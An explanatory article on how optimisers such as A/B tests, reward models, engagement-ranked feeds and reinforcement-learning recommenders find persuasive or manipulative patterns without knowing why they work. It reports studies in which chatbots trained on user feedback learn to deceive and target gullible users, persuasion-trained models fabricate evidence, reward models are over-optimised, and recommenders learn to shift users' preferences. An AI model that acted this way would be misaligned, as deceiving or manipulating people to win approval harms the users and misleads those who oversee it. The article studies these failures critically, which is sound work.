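# How optimisation finds persuasive and engaging patterns without knowing why they work

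## How a system can find what works without knowing why

Many companies decide what their digital products show people by testing options and measuring the results. A shopping site tests two page layouts and keeps the one that sells more. A chatbot company adjusts its model to give more of the kinds of reply that users rate with a thumbs-up. Both use an *optimiser*, meaning any procedure that tries outputs, scores them and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Engineers may run an optimiser by hand over several weeks, or software may run it continuously.

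An optimiser can find wording or a tone that influences people without anyone knowing why it works. It may work by informing people or by misleading them, and both can receive the same score.

### The loop

The procedure begins with variants, such as two layouts drawn by designers or several replies a language model generates to one question. People see the variants, and the system records their reactions as numbers, such as clicks or ratings. The operator or the software then shifts towards whatever scored well, and the next round starts from there.

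As an example of a single round, *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) describes a proposal at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to let advertisers add extra links to their ads. The team split users at random between the old layout and the new one, hoping to raise revenue per user without harming measures of how people used the site. The links raised revenue, but pages loaded more slowly and the user measures got worse, probably because the ads took up more room. After the team showed fewer ads to offset the extra space, the links still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year, with no net effect on users. The team had expected the links to succeed because they would take people straight to the page they wanted, but the experiment, which measured revenue and use, didn't test that reason.

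A system can also produce new variants without insight. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on ratings from *simulated users*, programs (usually language models) that stand in for people. The chatbot's replies varied only through random sampling. It was almost entirely well behaved at first, but within a few rounds of retraining it was producing harmful replies that won approval.

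### What the objective contains

Written as a formula, the loop pushes up one quantity:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[s(x,y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the context, such as a user's question or click history, and $y$ is the output. The *policy* $\pi$ assigns each possible output a probability in that context, $s(x,y)$ is the score, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives the objective for training language models in this form, with a cap on how far the policy may move from its starting point.

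The formula has no term for why a person reacts. Suppose a chatbot has two possible answers to a question, and users approve of answer A 60% of the time and answer B 50% of the time. A policy that picks each equally often has an expected score of 0.55, and one that always picks A has an expected score of 0.60. The optimiser can move from the first policy to the second using only the two approval rates. The calculation is the same whether users prefer A because it is clearer or because it flatters them.

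The same holds for the standard rule by which software improves a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[s(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The gradient on the right is computed from the model's own probabilities and gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make output $y$ more likely. The person contributes only the multiplier $s$, so any other source of the same scores would produce the same update.

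Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used an objective of this kind to train language models to persuade. The models acted as prosecutors in historical cases from London's Old Bailey, while a second language model acted as juror and reported its probability of conviction, $\mu$, after each of three turns. The reward was

$$r=\mu_3-\mu_0+0.1\,r_f,$$

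the juror's final belief minus its initial belief, plus a small bonus $r_f$ for correct formatting. Sound argument and invented evidence therefore earn the same reward if they move the juror equally far. When Wei and colleagues compared 42 persuasion strategies, logical appeals went with larger shifts in belief, and so did false information and misrepresentation. Fabrication rose sharply during training. Since the juror was a program, the experiment is evidence about what such a reward permits, and much weaker evidence about what sways a human jury.

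### Ways of running it

An *A/B test* is a live experiment that randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Both groups use the product over the same period, so any gap in the results must be due to the difference between the versions or to chance. Kohavi (2016) writes in *Online Controlled Experiments* that such experiments "tell you which variant won, not why".

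*Reinforcement learning* automates the loop. A program acts, receives a numerical reward and changes its policy so that it takes well-rewarded actions more often. The reward may arrive several steps after the action that led to it.

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so chatbot developers often train a *reward model*, which learns from human reactions to predict an output's score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual sequence, in which developers train a language model to respond to users' questions, fit a reward model to human preferences, then optimise the language model to get high ratings from the reward model.

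*Best-of-n sampling* gets higher-scoring replies through selection alone, without changing the language model. The system generates $n$ candidate replies and sends the one the reward model scores highest. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 candidates scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5.

Each of these methods usually works on a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of what they want. Lambert calls the reward signal in chatbot training "at best a proxy objective". The more developers optimise a proxy, the more its errors matter. A reply can rank first because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a wider search turns up more overrated replies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this effect using a fixed "gold" reward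 model in place of human judges. As they optimised against a proxy of that model, the gold score first rose and then fell under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, a pattern researchers call over-optimisation.

How much improvement can selection alone account for? Aouad and colleagues built a mathematical model in which the true quality of every possible reply is an independent random draw from a bell curve. In such a world there is no theory of quality to discover, because learning that one reply is good gives no information about any other. They proved that the average gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

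$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality, $K$ measures how far the policy may move, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. They then trained real reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and a curve of this shape fitted the measured gains closely, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation. That is good evidence that the size of the gains needs no appeal to understanding. It says less about what the networks learn internally, since real reward models do generalise from one reply to another, and a large reward model, not a group of people, supplied the preferences.

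### Engagement, persuasion and manipulation

*Engagement* is measured use of a product, such as clicks, time spent, conversation length and return visits. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) defines it as behaviour in the normal course of using a platform that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that a user may reply to a post out of anger or watch addictive videos out of temptation, so engagement does not always indicate value. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) adds that behavioural signals over-represent fast, emotional reactions, so a ranking system trained on them learns more about what people react to than about what they would choose on reflection. Engagement can even rise when a product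 gets worse. Kohavi and Longbotham note that a search engine with worse results gets more queries in the short term, because people have to search again.

*Persuasion* is a change in a person's beliefs, attitudes or actions caused by a message, whether or not the means are fair. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish rational persuasion from *manipulation*. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making.

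El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, as when a fitness coach cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames a client about their body. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation must be intentional or hidden. El-Sayed and colleagues quote an account that requires both, but their own working definition of manipulative output requires neither, so it can be applied to a system whose intentions are in doubt. It also covers output that is likely to convince, so a failed attempt still counts. Researchers accordingly measure both a system's *propensity*, which is how often it uses manipulative tactics, and its *efficacy*, which is how far its outputs change people.

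*Sycophancy* means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 for this fault. *Gameable feedback* is approval that a system can win by harmful or deceptive means.

### What an explanation would add

A *psychological explanation* is an account of why a pattern affects people, and it must correctly predict cases not yet tried. Kohavi uses a story from medicine to show what can go wrong without this kind of understanding. In the eighteenth century James Lind, a naval doctor, gave each of six pairs of sailors with scurvy a different treatment, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered. Lind did not know that vitamin C had cured them, and he later treated patients with lemon juice he had concentrated by heating, which destroyed the vitamin. If he had known the cause, he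 would have known which other foods to try and that he should not heat the juice.

A product test can show that a change works without showing why. Suppose a red badge on an app's icon raises return visits in a two-week test. If the badge works by telling people about messages they want to read, the effect should last, and it should be absent in people who have no messages. If it works through novelty, the effect should fade within weeks. The badge might also play on a fear of missing out, in which case it may affect anxious users most and harm them. The two-week average is consistent with all three explanations. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend running longer experiments where a novelty effect is plausible, and separately analysing groups that may respond differently. Both help, but someone must first suspect the problem and have a measure that would detect it.

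Practitioners reasonably argue that there is little need to predict the result when testing an idea takes little time and money. Kohavi advises teams to stop debating such ideas and test them. The theories that product teams already hold don't have a good record either. Kohavi and Longbotham report that only about a third of the ideas tested on Microsoft's experimentation platform improved the metric they were meant to improve. The argument is strong for a change of layout, but much weaker where the harm takes months to appear or the trial itself would cause it.

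Reward models can predict how people will react to outputs that nobody has rated, but they give no reasons for their predictions and are reliable only near the examples they were trained on. Over-optimisation begins when the search reaches outputs for which the predictions fail, and the proxy score can keep rising after that point. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends checking the final system against human judgements that were not used in its training.

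### Three claims that need separate evidence

"The system found it by itself" can mean that the designers did not intend the pattern, that they cannot explain it, or that the system has no model of its users. People often treat these as the same claim, but any of them can be true while the others are false.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that a system can come to manipulate people against its designers' wishes, either by imitating manipulative human text or because manipulation raises its score. In one of their examples, a recommender rewarded for engagement steers users into a long video series, and people keep watching because of the time they have already put in. Nobody had to plan this, though psychologists would recognise it as the sunk-cost fallacy. Williams and colleagues' chatbot told simulated users that failed bookings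 had gone through. This is also easy to explain, because the users could not see the error and tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it. Carroll and colleagues add that a lack of intent does not relieve designers of responsibility for the safety of what they build.

People can also intend an effect without being able to explain it. Lind meant to cure scurvy, but he didn't know why his treatment worked. A company that tests variants of its site and releases whichever one keeps people there longest intends that effect, but may not know how the variant produces it.

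A *user model* is any internal representation of a user's traits or state that a system uses to choose its output. A simple A/B test has none, because it keeps only one average for each version. A personalised recommender often has an explicit one, such as a profile built from past clicks. Language models are harder to classify. Carroll and colleagues observe that any world model such a system has is often implicit and hard to access. The designers' inability to explain a pattern is therefore no evidence that the system lacks a user model, since they may have failed to find it.

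A system's behaviour only partly shows what it has learned. In one experiment, Williams and colleagues made a small minority of the simulated users gullible, and the chatbot learned to give harmful replies to them while treating the rest properly. The network must have distinguished the two groups somehow. It could have used a representation of a gullible person or reacted to certain words in the prompt. Finding out which requires testing the network's internal workings or testing the chatbot on new users described in different words.

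## Testing variants and ranking feeds by engagement

A headline test is one of the simplest optimisers. Suppose a news site has two headlines for the same article and shows each to 1,000 visitors, assigned at random. Headline A gets 30 clicks and headline B gets 45, though some of that gap could be luck.

### A headline test, step by step

To judge how likely B is to be better, a statistician can begin by treating every possible click rate as equally likely (a "uniform prior") and then update on the counts. This gives a probability distribution for each headline's true click rate, $\theta$:

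$$\theta_A\sim\mathrm{Beta}(1+30,\;1+970),\qquad\theta_B\sim\mathrm{Beta}(1+45,\;1+955)$$

The distributions centre on about 3.1% and 4.6%. The difference between them averages 1.5 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.86, so zero lies about 1.75 standard deviations below the average. The probability that B is really better is therefore about 96%.

The editor could now publish B, or use *Thompson sampling*, which gives each headline a share of the views equal to its probability of being better. For each new visitor, the software draws one value at random from each headline's distribution and shows the headline with the higher draw. B's draw is higher about 96% of the time, so B gets about 96% of the views. The software updates the counts after each view, whether or not the visitor clicks. If the next 1,000 visitors click at the same rates as before, the probability that B is better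 rises to about 98% and A's share of the views falls to about 2%, whereas an ordinary test would still give A half.

The whole calculation uses four numbers, the views and clicks for each headline, and nobody has learned why B won.

### Upworthy's headline tests

The largest public record of this kind of selection comes from Upworthy, an American media company that tested packages of headlines and images for every article. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) released the 32,487 tests that the company ran between January 2013 and April 2015. The tests compared 150,817 packages, which received 538 million views and about 8.2 million clicks.

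Upworthy's optimisation relied partly on editors' judgement. Software showed each visitor a random package, while editors watched the views and clicks on a dashboard. They stopped the test when they felt they had seen enough, without calculating in advance how many views it needed. They usually published the winner but sometimes overruled the result. The dashboard's "significance" column compared a package with those in earlier tests, using a formula that the company kept changing, and did not measure statistical significance.

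Single tests were noisy. The archive's totals give about 3,570 views per package and a click rate of 1.5%. At those numbers, the gap between two packages must exceed a third of the click rate to be significant at the usual 5% level. Smaller patterns show up only when someone pools thousands of tests.

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) compared headlines for the same story in 12,448 of the tests and counted their positive and negative words. These tests covered 53,699 headlines and 205 million views. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one negative word would raise an average click rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%. A single test would need roughly two million views per headline to detect a difference that small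 reliably.

Random assignment establishes that one headline beat another, but not which words were responsible, because editors did not insert negative words at random. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and complexity, but other features of negative headlines may explain some of their success.

Psychologists have a theory that fits the main result: people give more attention to negative information, perhaps because it may warn them of a threat. Robertson and colleagues registered their predictions before they saw the main data, and the predictions about positive and negative words held. They also expected words of anger, fear and sadness to raise clicks and words of joy to lower them. Words of sadness and joy had the predicted effects, but anger had no detectable effect and fear reduced clicks, which fits poorly with an explanation based on threat. Robertson and colleagues suggest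 that fear and anger matter more when people share news publicly than when they click in private, which is plausible but still needs its own test.

Editors could choose winning headlines without knowing any of this theory. Upworthy presented itself as a positive news outlet, and its headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) later analysed 43,932 headlines and found that language about group identity adds to the effect of negative wording.

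### How a feed ranks posts

A social media platform chooses among far more items, and many posts are too new to have a useful click record. Platforms therefore train models to predict what each user will do with each post. A simplified ranking formula is

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_k w_k\,\hat p_k(u,i),$$

where $\hat p_k(u,i)$ is the predicted probability that user $u$ will take action $k$ on post $i$, and $w_k$ is the weight that the platform gives to that action. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The real system was messier than a weighted sum. According to Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s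 recommender systems*, it also marked down older tweets and gave users reputation scores.

The weights can matter as much as the predictions. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm*, point out that Twitter, now called X, has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. A reply written in disgust counts as much as a friendly one. Suppose a reply has a weight of 27 and a like has a weight of 1. An invented post with a photograph of a garden has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply, so it scores $0.05+27\times0.002=0.104$. Another invented post, insulting a political party, has a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores $0.02+27\times0.01=0.29$. The insult ranks well above the garden, although fewer than half as many people would like it.

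Ranking an insulting post higher brings it more views and replies, and those replies become training data for the next version of the prediction model. People who post may notice what does well and produce more of it. The platform also runs A/B tests on whole ranking systems and keeps those that bring users back, so the ranking formula goes through the same kind of selection. The ranking score covers only a user's immediate reactions to one post, unlike a policy that plans over several steps.

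### Do clicks reveal what people want?

Defenders of engagement ranking can appeal to what economists call *revealed preference*, the idea that choices show what people want. Survey answers commit people to nothing, so people may describe the reader they would like to be. Platforms also have far more clicks than survey answers. In Twitter's internal experiments, users spent more time on the site with engagement ranking than with a reverse chronological feed, even though they were free to switch to the chronological one. If a feed is full of angry posts, that may be because the user chose to follow angry people.

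In an audit published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, Milli and colleagues set out to separate these possibilities. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown each of them. The researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users, who had not seen the feed first, rated all of these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Comparing the two sets takes account of whom people follow, and asking what users wanted to see tests the ranking against their stated preferences.

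The engagement ranking selected tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, users felt worse about those opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. The effects on anger and on stated preference depended on the kind of tweet:

| Effect of engagement ranking, in standard deviations | All tweets | Political tweets |
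|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the tweets the ranking chose overall, which is consistent with the revealed-preference defence that engagement shows what people want. Users' own reports contradict that defence for political tweets, though the effect is modest. The accounts they followed don't explain the extra anger.

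Milli and colleagues also ranked tweets by stated preference. They scored each tweet 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the user wanted to see more like it, and kept the ten highest out of roughly twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, mainly because it showed fewer tweets from political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A platform that followed people's stated wishes might therefore show them fewer opposing views. However, the pool was small and about half of it came from engagement ranking, so it may have contained few civil tweets from opponents to promote.

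The audit measured responses at only one point in time, so it can't show lasting changes in attitude. Its participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole. Milli and colleagues note that a separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which ran for up to three months, found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political camps.

A more recent study by Epstein and colleagues helps to explain the gap between engagement and stated wishes. In late 2024, they compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. For posts that the ranking promoted, the correlation was −0.15, and the mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans. In a replication, the promoted posts slightly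 matched Republicans' values.

Likes and reposts agreed with users' stated values, while replies agreed much less and, for Democrats, went slightly against them. People often reply to argue, and if the platform treats those replies as strong evidence of interest, it will send users more of what they object to. This part of the analysis used only 961 engagement events from 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues have not tested the mechanism causally. Still, the result exposes a weakness in the defence that behaviour reveals preferences, because likes and replies are both behaviour, and when they conflict the platform has to decide which of them reveals a preference.

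The young adults studied in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished between content that draws engagement and content that an ideal feed should put first. Independent researchers have begun to test alternative rankings. Northwestern University (2026) reports that one of these cut exposure to toxic content without reducing enjoyment.

### Where selection breaks

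Even if clicks measured exactly what a company wanted, testing could still pick the wrong variant. Upworthy's tests compared about five packages on average. Suppose all five have the same true click rate and each gets 3,570 views. The one with the most clicks will, on average, appear about 16% better than it is. Publishing it does no harm to that article, since the others were no better, but an editor who copies its style in future will be relying on a result that was due to chance.

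Running more tests makes false positives more likely. A team that tries 20 changes with no effect, using a 5% significance threshold, has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Watching a test and stopping it once a gap appears, as Upworthy's editors could, raises the risk further, because each check is another chance to mistake random variation for a real effect.

Faults in the test itself can be hard to spot. Matias (2024) reports that about 22% of Upworthy's tests were probably not properly randomised. The likely cause was a cache, an outside service that stored copies of pages to handle heavy traffic. It seems to have shown everyone the same package for a while, then switched to another. Upworthy could not have found this fault by checking its own code. Several research teams, including Robertson's, repeated their analyses without the suspect tests and got nearly the same results,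 but an editor relying on one of those tests could have been misled.

A test also measures only what happens before it ends. Upworthy recorded whether a visitor clicked, so a headline that disappointed readers and drove them away a month later could still win. Effects can also fade. Robertson and colleagues found that headlines from later in Upworthy's life got far fewer clicks. In their model, the odds of a click fell by about 27% for each standard deviation increase in the site's age, and rose by 1.5% for each standard deviation increase in negative wording. They suggest that the style worked best while it was new. But this compares headlines from different times, and random assignment within each test can't rule out changes in the site or its audience as the cause.

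The audience could change from one day to the next. Upworthy's staff told Matias and colleagues that when an article about a celebrity spread widely, the celebrity's fans could briefly make up most of the people in a test. A headline that won that test might lose with the next day's visitors.

### Headlines and adverts written by models

Language models make it very easy to produce new variants, and the more variants a site tests, the more likely it is that the winner was just lucky. If a site divided the traffic from the five-package example among 50 equally good headlines, each would get about 357 views, and the top one would appear roughly twice as good as it really was. Developers therefore use reward models to guide or screen the candidates before users see them. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Meta staff used a reward model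 to train AdLlama, a model that writes adverts, and ran A/B tests.

*Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese technology company Baidu that combines most of the methods in this section. The developers first trained a reward model on eight million pairs of headlines in which one had a significantly higher click rate. They then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write a varied set of headlines for each item. The reward for this training combined predicted clicks with variety, novelty and a check that the headline was faithful to the content.

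The system uses Thompson sampling, with the same Beta distributions as in the example above, to test the new headlines on users alongside the original. It drops a candidate once the estimated probability that the candidate is worse is high enough. Once there is enough data, another model chooses a headline for each user based on features such as age, education, estimated spending and recent interests.

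In a live test on a platform with about 100 million daily users, the system raised the click rate by 2.57% over the original headlines and time spent by 0.87%. Chen and colleagues take the extra time as confirmation that the headlines were not just clickbait. It is some evidence that people were not clicking and leaving at once, but time spent is itself a form of engagement.

In an offline experiment, Chen and colleagues removed the faithfulness check from the reward. The predicted click score rose from 11.4 to 12.8, while a score for how well the articles supported the headlines fell from 80 to 47. The model had found headlines that the reward model rated highly but the articles did not justify. The experiment used predicted clicks, so it is unknown whether real users would have clicked on these headlines more.

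*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) proposes a different safeguard, in which one guide model steers the wording towards engagement, another steers it away from clickbait, and the operator can adjust the balance between them. In both designs, the developers had to add a separate standard of accuracy or restraint because the click objective did not contain one.

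Training on click records can make a language model much better at predicting which headline will win. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) tested whether a model with eight billion parameters could predict which of two Upworthy headlines would get more clicks. It picked the winner in 53.7% of 2,892 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. After training on clicks from earlier Upworthy tests, the same model was right 86.5% of the time. Even a trained model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 83.2%, compared with 72.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which had no such training. These figures cover only pairs with a clear winner, all from one publisher. When Jung and An trained the larger model to predict watch time for short videos from text, its accuracy was only 56%, where guessing would again give 50%.

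The model learned, among other patterns, that headlines with a question mark tended to lose. Before training it had favoured these headlines, but afterwards it marked them down about as strongly as the real clicks did. Jung and An caution that this shows what the model weighs, "not why readers clicked". Readers may find questions evasive, or they may have grown tired of a familiar trick, and Upworthy's click records alone can't show which.

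## Learning to steer people over repeated interactions

A headline test counts one click per visitor and treats the audience as fixed. But people who use a recommender every day change, because what they watched last week can affect what they want to watch today. If developers reward an optimiser for total clicks over weeks or months, it can score higher by recommending something a person is unlikely to click now if doing so makes them easier to satisfy later.

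### Recommendation as a sequence of decisions

Researchers describe such problems as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the system is in a *state* $s$, takes an *action* $a$, such as recommending an article, and collects a reward $r$, such as 1 for a click. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. The optimiser looks for the policy with the highest expected total over $h$ recommendations,

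$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}\gamma^{t}r_t\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. When $\gamma=0$ only the next click matters, and researchers call the system *myopic*.

A user's preferences belong in the state because they affect the next click, but the system can observe only behaviour. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the example of two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs, so Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a hidden variable for the user's preferences, which recommendations can change. A system can then get more clicks by matching a person's preferences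 or by changing them.

An invented example shows how a system can get more clicks by changing how a user responds. Suppose a user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing posts, and the system will make 30 recommendations. Showing only left-wing posts brings 12 clicks on average. Suppose also that each right-wing post irritates the user and multiplies their click rate on left-wing posts by 1.1, up to a ceiling of 75%. The first right-wing post reduces the expected clicks from that recommendation by 0.3 but adds 0.04 to the expected clicks from every left-wing post after it, so it increases the total if at least eight left-wing posts follow. Seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones bring about 18 clicks. A myopic system would never choose this plan, because a left-wing post always has the better chance of an immediate click.

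An algorithm can find it without representing opinions at all. *Q-learning*, a standard method of reinforcement learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it adjusts the estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. If users who see right-wing posts early on click more later, the estimate for showing those posts early goes up.

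### Steering real people in three tasks

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested this kind of learning on people. Reinforcement learning needs far more trials than volunteers can provide, so they first collected choices from people doing each task in its ordinary form. They then trained recurrent neural networks, which carry a summary of earlier events from step to step, to predict each person's next choice. The networks had only 3 to 10 units.

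Dezfouli and colleagues then froze the network and trained a second program, the "adversary", against it. The adversary earned a reward whenever the simulated person did what the researchers wanted. They then used the trained adversary on new people recruited online. In two of the tasks, the network tracked each person's choices as they made them, and the adversary used the network's internal state to decide what to do next.

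| Task | People used to train the predictor | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | Chose the target square 70% of the time, against an even split of 50% |
| Pressing or withholding a key | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Investing with a partner | 232 | 209 (profit version), 155 (fair version) | Profit version earned more; fair version narrowed the gap in earnings |

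All of these differences were statistically significant ($p<0.001$).

The two-square task came from an academic competition. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) launched it to compare psychological principles with quantitative models as ways of influencing choices. Participants repeatedly picked a square, and a smiley face worth one cent marked a rewarded choice. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so it could not simply give the target square more rewards.

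To find out how the adversary managed this, Dezfouli and colleagues ran it against the network and examined the sequences. The adversary first rewarded the target square several times in a row. Once the network predicted that the person would keep choosing the target, the adversary assigned rewards to the other square, where the person was unlikely to find them. It then rewarded the target only occasionally, to save rewards for later, and briefly increased them if the person chose the other square. Some simulated people tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try at the other square, so the adversary put a reward on the other square just as they were about to leave it.

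These tactics depended on how people choose. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against a Q-learning program, and it drew that program to the target 73% of the time. The same adversary succeeded only 58% of the time against the network trained on human choices, and the adversary trained for humans succeeded only 55% of the time against Q-learning. Nobody gave the adversary the idea of occasional reward, which psychologists have long studied as partial reinforcement.

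In the key-pressing task, people saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the common kind but not for the rare kind, which made up 10%. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and got no information about a person's responses. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people make more mistakes, but still spread them out, probably because a cluster would have kept people alert. The increase of 2.2 errors is the weakest of the three results, because Dezfouli and colleagues gathered the random-order data first and tested the adversary later, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

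In each of the investment game's ten rounds, a participant received 20 units and sent some to the adversary. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the adversary returned a share. The profit version repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75% to encourage them. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the fair version to make the two players' total earnings equal. When a participant invested 10 units, it returned about a third of the resulting 30, which left both players with roughly 20. The same procedure can learn to exploit trust or to reward it, depending on what it is trained to maximise.

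The experiments are good evidence that a policy trained against a predictor of human choices can also work on real people, though they don't settle whether the network understood people or only predicted them. The adversary was somewhat less effective on people, drawing them to the target square 70% of the time, compared with 76% for the network. An adversary can also push people into situations that the original data did not cover, where the network's predictions may be poor. The tasks were short, the stakes were a few cents, and nobody measured whether participants behaved differently afterwards.

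Later work applied the method to more realistic decisions, though one decision at a time. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) trained small networks to predict how people respond to an AI system's advice and its explanation of that advice. They then searched for explanations to push people towards particular answers. In one task, participants guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the altered explanations pushed them to say yes for men and no for women. Across four such tasks, the altered explanations made people's decisions significantly less fair, and participants generally noticed nothing odd. When Li and Yin aimed for correct answers instead, the method improved decisions in most tasks.

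### Incentives that myopia was supposed to hide

A recommender can learn to change its users even if, as a precaution, it is rewarded only for the next click. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed how this can happen. *Auto-induced distributional shift* means a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm causes. A system scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions, or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. It might change what individuals like, or drive away the less predictable users. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when the learning method would not lead a system to act on it, even with unlimited training.

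They tested this with a game in which cooperating loses a learner half a point now but gains it one point in the next round. A myopic learner should never cooperate, and ordinary myopic learners almost never did. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners then often cooperated, although each still trained only on its immediate reward. Those that cooperated were gaining points from their earlier cooperation when the learners were compared, so they were more likely to be kept. Even without population-based training, a myopic form of Q-learning cooperated 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five, because its estimates mixed the effect of its current action with that of its previous one.

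Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which seeing a topic always increased a user's interest in it, and users who liked the top article came back more. Because of this built-in effect, interests drifted under every training method, but they drifted faster and further with population-based training. One proposed remedy was to move learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked well in the simple game but failed in the news recommender.

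Platforms' A/B tests of whole ranking systems are also an outer loop, so they could favour a ranker that changes its users, even if that ranker was trained only on immediate clicks. The toy model shows that this is possible, but does not measure how often it happens.

### User tampering in simulation

Kasirzadeh and Evans studied systems that do plan ahead. They define *user tampering* as a recommender manipulating a user's opinions as part of a policy to maximise long-term engagement. Tampering is "learnable" if changing the user's preferences would raise the system's expected reward. A system "exploits" it if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations could not affect preferences. A recommender can therefore change its users' opinions by accident without exploiting tampering in this sense.

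Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea with simulated users who received 30 political posts each, from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. In the simulation, seeing posts from the opposing side made left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on posts from their own. This rule was a heavily simplified version of field research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation. They trained a Q-learning recommender on five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and rewarded it for clicks.

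With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence on centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, although these users seldom clicked on them. In the second half it showed left-wing posts, which drew the extra clicks. With right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped. Centrists, whose preferences were fixed in the simulation, mostly got centrist posts. The recommender went through the same phases with simulated users who had not been part of its training.

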